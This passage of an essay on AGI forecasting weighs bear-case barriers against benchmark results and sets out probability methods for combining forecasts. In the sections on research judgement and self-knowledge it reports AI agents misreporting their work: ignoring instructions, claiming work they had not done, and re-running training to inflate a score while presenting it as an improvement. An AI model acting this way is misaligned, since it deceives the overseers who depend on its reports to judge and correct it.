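Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. A child learns how objects behave by watching and handling them. Text leaves out most of this knowledge because writers take it for granted. LeCun wants to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data, predict the results of possible actions using a simplified internal model of the world, and choose the action with the best predicted result.

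He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model never recovers. An answer of n tokens then stays on course with probability:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has no errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost always has at least one.

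Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and badly on cases outside that range. For example, the rule x + 0 = x works for every number, but a network that has learned the pattern from examples may fail on an unusual number. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules like this one. He attributes invented facts and unreliable reasoning to the lack of such methods.

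LeCun and Marcus both expect scaled-up language models to fall short of AGI, but they disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants a different kind of neural network, while Marcus wants to add something that isn't a neural network. Evidence for one proposal is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Unfamiliar tasks and ARC-AGI-3

The claim that AI can't cope with unfamiliar tasks has the best-known test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People with no preparation have solved all 135.

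The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) explains how the scoring works. For each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1% for the level. The formula gives a low score to a model that tries everything until something works, so a score of 5% doesn't mean the model solved 5% of the games.

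The best score on the benchmark at launch was 0.37%. ARC Prize's revised figures in April put Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (2026), Alberto recorded the next few scores and extrapolated from the trend to predict that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year.

| Model | Reported | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% |
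| GPT-5.5 | By July 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Growth in computing power can't explain this by itself, because a fourfold increase per year is only a doubling in six months. Companies may have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, and compares the model's result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less and only tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

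Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests. This seems the most reasonable reading of the results.

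GPT-6 Astra's notes also bear on what LeCun and Marcus say is missing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Astra invented an algebraic shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In doing so, a language model built a working model of an unfamiliar world and wrote it in symbols. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. Marcus could fairly count that test in his favour, since the programs are symbolic software. LeCun could say that a grid with fixed rules has little in common with a physical setting such as a kitchen.

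### Does a harness that supplies memory remove the barrier?

Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It lets the model keep the notes it chooses to write between moves. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter summarises the earlier parts, which is called compaction.

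OpenAI had tested these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

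TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. The harness clearly matters a great deal. But the headline is only half right, because the model improved too. Sol had the same two kinds of memory and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games, and on the standard harness Astra's score was eight times Sol's.

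Whether this counts depends on what is in the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. This shows why he draws the line there, since people had done the learning and put the results in the software.

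The Provider Adapter lets Astra store its own discoveries, much as a person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. AGI forecasts are normally about whole systems, and companies sell these models with memory included, so it makes sense to count the 99.9% result. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. In a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) launch page, Kamradt called this effectively human parity on the benchmark.

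Transfer to unfamiliar tasks is a much weaker barrier than it was, because the best systems no longer fail its best-known test, ARC Prize's set of games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Cost is another limit. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is $139 a game if it covered all 135 games and more if it didn't. Human testers got about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for finishing. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows AGI to cost five times as much as human labour, and Astra exceeds that limit on these games.

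### Learning continually without forgetting

An employee who has been in a job for six months knows things that nobody wrote down. A language model's developers fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. After that, the model can take in new information only as text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, and it loses that information when the text is removed. Developers can train the weights further, but new training tends to overwrite older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

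AGI needs some way of learning on the job, but it may not need to change its weights if good notes and a large enough context window serve the same purpose. Astra's record of each ARC-AGI-3 game is a small example of this. However, summaries can lose information. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-day experiment in which agents acknowledged rules about page limits and time at the start and later ignored them, partly because the software lost the rules when it compacted the agents' history.

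Epoch AI ran the most direct test of continual learning, which Kirgis and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times and could write down lessons after each attempt. None of them improved. The result may already be out of date, though it appears to support the bear case strongly. The same three models scored 1.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3, where a successor reached 62.7% within months. The board-game test also measures only whether models learn from their own notes, not whether further training makes them forget. Continual learning can't be judged as a barrier until someone runs a test of this kind on several generations of models, including the newest.

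### Long-range planning

Ruthenis attributes failures on long tasks to models losing sight of the goal, while LeCun's formula attributes them to small errors adding up. One objection to the formula is that it assumes a model never notices its mistakes, in which case longer reasoning would make answers worse. But on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, although it scored 35.2% with no reasoning.

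Results on real work are also hard to reconcile with the idea that errors simply accumulate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, a 46% success rate on each would give about 21% on the whole (0.46 × 0.46), well below the estimated 35%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't prove that agents recover from their errors, but the results show no sign of a barrier as tasks get longer.

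The best broad test of long professional tasks is Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best system, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that in June, Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Those results may come from an earlier version of the exam, so the comparison doesn't show that the pass rate has doubled.

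Planning has weakened as a barrier. Systems still fail more than half of these tasks, and their time horizon is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. But their results have been improving as developers add compute and training. The main reservation is that the exam's tasks have verifiable outcomes. The best result on the messier tasks of AA-Briefcase was only about 3%.

### Causal reasoning and research judgement

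Causal reasoning means working out what would happen if something changed, which is harder than noticing what usually goes together. Because text is full of other people's conclusions about causes, a model might repeat them fluently and still be unable to discover a cause for itself. ARC-AGI-3 tests discovery, because a player learns the rules by acting and seeing what happens. ARC Prize says the benchmark required AI to build causal models of its games efficiently, and that Astra has met that requirement. Causal reasoning has therefore become a weaker barrier in small worlds that react the same way every time.

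Research is harder because results are noisy and there is no set list of possible moves. A researcher has to decide which experiment would settle a question and when to give up on an idea. AI does this badly, possibly because research, like business strategy, rarely produces quick, checkable answers to train on.

Kirgis and colleagues tested it with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has shifted from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments to work on each question. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

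The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers. The only technical fault they couldn't fix themselves was a bug in the harness. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues describe five failings: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, unimaginative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and drifting from instructions.

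How the agents worked is more informative than their scores. Their early ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents rejected good ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for could work. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. They finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

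A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software produced most of the same failings, which makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation. However, Sol used its entire budget in just over two days. The study is also limited because it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

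Later tests with different designs support the same conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Fable achieved nothing useful. Sol's technique achieved at most 35% of the human method's gains, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied older methods. Newer models that already knew the paper did better but still couldn't match its results, so the difficulty lies both in having good ideas and in making them work.

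Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and the conditions a good result would have to meet. Nine agents, which had these conditions in their instructions and no time limit, wrote 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often by claiming work the agent hadn't done or reporting numbers that didn't match its own records. The pass rule is strict, because a paper that fails one item fails overall.

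A study of 936 AI agents that worked for 12 weeks across human-operated laboratories had more favourable results. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the agents' papers scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

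Research judgement is the strongest barrier left in the bear case. Any demanding definition of AGI requires it, and current systems fail several independent tests of it. But nobody has shown that growing inputs can't produce it, because the tests are only months old. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have done a year ago. In Lee and colleagues' test, only GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check, and Astra passed it 11 times out of 15. Astra was also the grader, so its lead warrants some caution.

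Developers could also plausibly train models to have better judgement by rewarding work that passes AI review, if AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

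A bull can also argue that AI could speed up AI research without this kind of judgement, because people could choose the questions and leave the rest to agents. Kirgis and colleagues accept that this is possible. But OpenAI's figures suggest that agents can't yet do the rest reliably either. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Code is usually easier to check than a research plan, so a lack of checkable answers can't fully explain the agents' failures.

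### Knowing what one does not know

A person who isn't sure of an answer can look it up, ask for help or decline the job. A model learns to produce likely text, and most tests give no credit for admitting doubt, so little encourages it to learn when to stop. Knowing when to stop matters more as tasks get longer, since an employer can't leave an agent alone for a week if it doesn't notice when it has failed.

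In the clearest test, models predict whether they have completed a task successfully. Kirgis and colleagues report that in their earlier reliability experiments, frontier models remained poor at telling their successes from failures even as their accuracy improved. This is the kind of evidence the third condition requires, because inputs and scores both grew and this ability didn't keep up. In the research experiments, the agents' own reviewers mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

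Some misleading reports come from dishonesty rather than poor self-knowledge, and training may fix one problem without fixing the other. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 repeated almost identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", in its words. It knew that this would inflate its score, but it presented the result as an improvement. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating in their agents' work.

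This barrier still stands, though the evidence for it is thinner than for research judgement and predates Astra. Astra's integrity results in Lee and colleagues' test suggest that it may be weakening, but they measure honest reporting, which is not quite the same as this barrier.

### The record of earlier barrier claims

People have often claimed that a task would require general intelligence, or that a given type of AI would never do it, and been wrong. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no system trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about such situations. Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released.

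Specialists have made the same mistake more recently. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game, but Astra needed about half as many as people on average. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators were better at predicting failures of judgement, and gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn even a weak acceptance.

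Marcus has also offered public bets, which are easier to grade than essays. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2029, with five tests that included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't accept. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks. One of them, learning a new video game within hours, now looks well within reach. But the list also includes a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery, and Brundage can't win without at least one of those. Marcus could therefore win even if AI has overcome most of the barriers he once named.

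Bears can reasonably reply to this record that passing a test need not show the ability it was meant to measure. Chess is the standard example. Douglas Hofstadter expected that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, but the programs that did it could do nothing else. The Witness results are a milder example. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (2026), say it has become harder to tell whether test results support the claims people make about agents.

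A bear who doubts every pass should also doubt failures, because a low score doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled when OpenAI stopped discarding the model's reasoning.

The reply can also make the bear case impossible to refute. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay complained that the results he said would change his mind, such as solving programming, were so close to AGI that they would give almost no warning. Another defended him, arguing that earlier tests had turned out to be much easier than AGI and only very hard ones were left. Both have a point, but a bear can avoid the problem by naming the next test before AI passes the current one and saying how much a pass would change their forecast.

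The record is also biased, because people remember the barrier claims that failed spectacularly and pay little attention to skills AI still lacks, such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen. The failed predictions are evidence that people are bad at predicting which tests AI won't pass next year. They are much less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because AGI may require AI to clear every one of these barriers, including any that nobody yet knows how to test.

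## Turning two opposed cases into one probability

A reader can find both the bull and bear cases convincing and still not know what probability to give AGI by 2030. An argument can persuade people because it is well written, but the probability of its conclusion depends on other things, such as how plausible the conclusion was beforehand and whether the same evidence would have turned up if the other case were right. For example, AI's disproof of a geometry conjecture gives little reason to prefer either case, because both sides could have expected it.

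### The mixture formula

To get a single number, a forecaster first has to say what it means for a case to be right. One way is to call the bull case right if current methods, scaled up and improved in ordinary ways, are enough for AGI, and the bear case right if AGI needs an idea that nobody has found yet. Exactly one of these is true, which can't be said of most published lists of arguments. The probability of AGI by a date T is then:

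P(AGI by T) = w × P(AGI by T if the bull case is right) + (1 − w) × P(AGI by T if the bear case is right)

Here w is the probability that the bull case is right. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance if the bull case is right and a 5% chance if the bear case is right, and sets w at 0.5:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 30% + 2.5% = 32.5%

The 60% allows for the possibility that current methods are enough for AGI but still don't produce it by 2030, for example because chips run short or governments order a pause. A forecaster who changes their mind about chip supply should therefore change the 60% and keep w the same. The 5% is above zero because someone could find the missing idea next year.

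*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies a formula of the same form to the risk that a physics experiment causes a catastrophe. A safety report's calculation gives the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. To get the actual probability, a reader also needs the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is. Similarly, a critic who shows that time horizons are a poor guide to office work has found a flaw in one argument for early AGI, but hasn't shown that the bear case is right, because AGI could still arrive early for another reason.

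### Why 50:50 is an assumption

People who can't choose between the cases often weight them equally. The result then depends on how they happened to divide up the possibilities, so equal weighting is less neutral than it looks. A forecaster could split the bear case in two, with one version in which AI lacks research judgement and another in which it can't learn on the job. If each of the three cases gets a weight of one third, the forecast for 2030 falls from 32.5% to 23%, even though the evidence and the conditional forecasts are the same. With the same evidence, splitting the bull case instead, into AGI through larger models and AGI through automated research, raises the forecast to 42%.

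Research on combining forecasts gives limited support to equal weights. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that the average of a group's forecasts is usually more accurate than the forecast of one member picked at random. It also notes that equal weights leave the average exposed to uninformed or malicious forecasters, and that averaging only the people with good records can reduce the error. Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI's arrival, so w has to be set by judging the arguments instead.

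The formula can also be run backwards to find the weight a forecast implies for the bull case. Someone who accepts the 60% and the 5% but puts AGI by 2030 at 50% must think the bull case has an 82% chance of being right, since (50 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5) is 0.82. Someone who puts AGI by 2030 at 10% must give the bull case a 9% chance. If a person disagrees with the weight their forecast implies, at least one of their numbers is wrong.

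Arguments about w can also distract from disagreement over the other two numbers. With equal weights, moving w by ten percentage points changes the forecast by 5.5 points, while moving the bull's conditional forecast by ten points changes it by 5. Two people can agree on whether current methods are enough and still disagree about the chance of AGI by 2030, because one expects those methods to produce AGI in three years and the other in fifteen.

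### Changing the weight when evidence arrives

Suppose somebody announces a new test, and the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of passing it within a year if the bull case is right and a 10% chance if the bear case is right. A pass is five times as probable under the bull case. This number, 0.5 ÷ 0.1, is the likelihood ratio, and the forecaster uses it to multiply the odds on the bull case:

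new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A weight of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. A pass makes them 5 to 1, which is a weight of 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The forecast for 2030 becomes:

0.83 × 60% + 0.17 × 5% ≈ 51%

If AI fails the test, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. The weight on the bull case falls to 0.36 and the forecast to about 25%. A failure moves the forecast much less than a pass does because AI had only an even chance of passing under the bull case.

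| Starting weight on the bull case | Forecast for 2030 before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 57% | 43% |

Two people who start at 0.2 and 0.8 are 33 percentage points apart before the test. After a pass they are still 22 points apart, even though they agree on exactly what the result means. A second pass on a separate test with the same likelihood ratio would narrow the gap to 7 points. A failure on the first test would hardly change the initial gap.

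The forecaster can also check the arithmetic before anyone runs the test. With equal starting weights, the overall chance of a pass is 30% (half of 50% plus half of 10%). Weighting the forecasts after a pass and after a fail by their chances gives 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 25%, which matches the original 32.5% apart from rounding. If the result were higher, the forecaster would expect to become more bullish on average, and should already have raised the forecast.

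These calculations assume that the result changes only the weight on each case, not the case's own forecast, which is often false. A pass this year may also be a sign that progress is quick, which makes AGI by 2030 more likely even to someone who was already sure of the bull case. Suppose that under the bull case the chance of AGI by 2030 is 70% after a pass and 50% after a failure, and that under the bear case it is 14% after a pass and 4% after a failure. Before the test, these still average out to 60% and 5%. But the simple calculation now understates the test's effect on the overall forecast. A pass raises it to 61% instead of 51%, and a failure lowers it to 20% instead of 25%.

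The likelihood ratio is also only as reliable as the bear's stated expectations. Many bears predict that AI will keep passing tests without becoming general. Such a bear might have given AI a 40% chance of passing this test, which would make the ratio 1.25 and raise the forecast only to 36%. Both versions of the bear case are reasonable before the result is known, but a bear who chooses between them afterwards can treat any result as unsurprising. A bull can do the same with failures.

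### Averaging dates and averaging forecasts

Averaging the dates from the two cases can produce a year that both sides consider unlikely. For example, if the bull expects AGI in 2030 and the bear expects it in 2050, the average is 2040.

Statisticians distinguish two ways of averaging forecasts, and *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* describes both for epidemic forecasts. To average probabilities, a forecaster picks a date and averages the two cases' probabilities of AGI by then, as the mixture formula does. To average quantiles, the forecaster picks a probability, such as 50%, and averages the dates by which the two cases reach it. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods on a pair of bell curves that are far apart. Averaging probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging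 quantiles gives a single peak in between, with thinner tails.

Their example can be restated in years, with the bull's curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and the bear's on 2050 with a standard deviation of 5 years. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives about a 3% chance that AGI arrives between mid-2037 and mid-2042, while averaging the dates gives about a 50% chance. Averaging the dates therefore turns a disagreement about whether AGI is near or far into a confident forecast of a date in between.

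The median of a two-peaked forecast can also mislead. In this example it falls in late 2036, when AGI is very unlikely to arrive, and it is extremely sensitive to w, the weight on the bull case. Raising w from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the median from 2043 to 2033, but raises the probability of AGI by 2035 only from 44% to 54%. People who follow the debate through medians could therefore mistake a small change of mind for a dramatic one, so a forecast of this shape is better stated as probabilities for several dates.

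Averaging dates is sometimes justified. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports findings that averaging quantiles can do better than averaging probabilities, partly because an average of probabilities tends to be underconfident. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) reports that experts give conflicting advice about which to average, and recommends making the choice empirically for each application. Averaging dates makes most sense when several people are estimating the same thing, such as when a factory will open, with slightly different errors, and much less sense when the forecasts come from two incompatible accounts of how AI works.

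*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes logarithmic pooling, which converts forecasts to odds and takes their geometric mean. Forecasts of 60% and 5% become odds of 1.5 and about 0.053. The square root of their product is about 0.28, which is a probability of 22%, well below the 32.5% from the mixture formula. Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to forecasts close to 0% or 100%, and it has typically done better than plain averaging on real data.

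The right figure depends on what the 60% and the 5% represent. If they are one person's forecasts on the assumption that each case is correct, the laws of probability require 32.5%. If they are the overall forecasts of two people, each of whom has already allowed for being wrong, 22% is a reasonable combined forecast. Writers on AGI often confuse the two by treating a famous bull's published forecast as the forecast "if the bull case is right". The published forecast usually already allows for the bull case being wrong, so the result counts the bull's doubts twice.

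### Must every hurdle fall?

Bears sometimes get a low number by multiplying. If AGI requires AI to clear five separate hurdles by 2030, such as learning on the job and research judgement, and each has a 60% chance of falling in time, then the chance that all five fall is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.8%

This is correct if the hurdles are independent, meaning that news about one says nothing about the others. They probably aren't. Suppose all five depend on a single unknown, such as whether training on checkable tasks also improves AI at everything else. In half of possible worlds it does, and each hurdle has a 95% chance of falling. In the other half it doesn't, and each has a 25% chance. Each hurdle still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all five fall is now:

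0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.25⁵ = 38.7% + 0.05% ≈ 39%

That is five times the earlier answer, from the same five estimates of 60%. Given only those estimates, the chance that all five hurdles are cleared could be anything from 0% to 60%, depending on how the hurdles are related.

Multiplication still works if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. A bear who uses 60% for all five hurdles assumes that clearing the earlier ones gives no evidence about the later ones. In this example, the first hurdle has a 60% chance of being cleared. If it is cleared, the forecaster is probably in the favourable kind of world, so the second has an 80% chance, the third 90%, the fourth 94% and the fifth 95%. These multiply to 39%.

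Bulls can make the same mistake in the opposite direction when they argue that there are many routes to AGI and only one has to work. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. But a shared cause could create two equally likely scenarios, one where each route has a 38% chance and one where each has a 2% chance. Each route would still have a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds would drop to 50%. Shared causes raise both the chance that everything succeeds and the chance that everything fails.

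### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on AGI by 2043

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Both writers worked in AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer as a director of AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

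| What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running AGI costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
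| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The demanding definition lowers the result much more than wars, pandemics and the other threats in the last five rows do. Without those five rows, the product would still be only 1.1%. Under a definition that covers only cognitive work and sets no price limit, the robot and running-cost rows would drop out and the other eight would multiply to about 4%, ten times the headline figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they would give higher probabilities for looser definitions, and they expect stunning progress in AI over the same 20 years.

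They write that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a small number, so a sceptic should ask whether the framework is fair. They argue that it is, because the steps are general enough to cover many different routes to AGI and the probabilities really are conditional. For example, in a world on course for AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but they also expect a higher risk of war.

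Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected mainly that most of the steps aren't separate pass-or-fail events. Very good algorithms reduce the computing power that AGI needs, and a very capable AI could do useful work with mediocre robots, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build, but not impossible. He compared the method to adding up five random quantities and assuming that the total can be above average only if all five are. He later withdrew part of this criticism because the paper does allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain when it estimates running costs.

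Sanders replied that the war estimate already excludes wars that wouldn't delay AGI past 2043, and that the cost estimate covers a wide range of possible computing needs. He thought their biggest disagreement was over how quickly AI would improve AI. He conceded that if it does so quickly, the paper's probabilities would look too low and too independent to someone with Christiano's view. AI that could do most research would be a shared cause, as in the five-hurdle example, because it would help with algorithms, running costs, robots and chip production at once.

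The mixture formula shows how much this possibility could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes over most research early enough to affect all five technical steps. In that world, let each technical step have an 80% chance and let the chance of avoiding every derailment be 60%, which makes transformative AGI by 2043 about 20% likely. In the other 90% of worlds, keep the original 0.4%:

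0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.4% ≈ 2.3%

This is nearly six times the published figure, and about 85% of it comes from the 10% of worlds in which AI speeds up research. To keep the total below 1%, a forecaster would have to be about 97% sure that AI won't take over research in this way. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is flawed, then the overall probability is just over one in a million. Very small estimates are unreliable because the chance of a flawed argument is usually larger than the estimate.

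That makes "under 1%" hard to defend, though 2.3% would still be a very bearish forecast for transformative AGI by 2043. Evidence since 2023 is a stronger reason to raise the estimate. Redwood Research found that a successful AI attempt at METR's tasks costs about 3% of what a person would cost. At least for software work, that is hard to reconcile with a 16% chance of meeting the price limit by 2043.

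### The multiple-stage fallacy and its defenders

Critics often say that such calculations commit the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's bid for the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

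According to Arbital, several errors tend to occur together. People forget to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier stages. Even when they remember, they adjust those probabilities too little, because imagining that Trump has won four stages is much less startling than watching him do it. They overlook ways to skip a stage, as Trump did when he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. And because most people are reluctant to write down 95% or 99%, a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. For example, someone who never gives a stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance.

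Silver later accepted some of this. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he admitted the early forecasts were a big mistake and hadn't come from a statistical model. In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. By his own account, the method made his estimate several times too low, but he was right to consider Trump's nomination unlikely. The nomination itself doesn't show that the low forecast was wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% after four stages is better evidence against Silver's calculation.

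Defenders of the method point out that multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, not a fallacy. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, an online essay from June 2023, takes a position between the defenders and the critics. It argues that critics overrate the problem of skipped stages and underrate correlation. In its account, when people imagine that an early prediction has turned out wrong, they adjust that prediction but not the habits of thought behind it, which then distort the later stages. The essay also notes that people often claim, without good evidence, that the method gives systematically low answers.

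A list of stages is useful for finding out where two people disagree, as the exchange between Christiano and Sanders shows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Arbital quotes, therefore goes too far when he calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommends never using it. The probability that comes from multiplying the stages together deserves less trust than the list, especially when it is very small and the person who wrote the list wanted it to be.

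### Why detailed stories seem too likely

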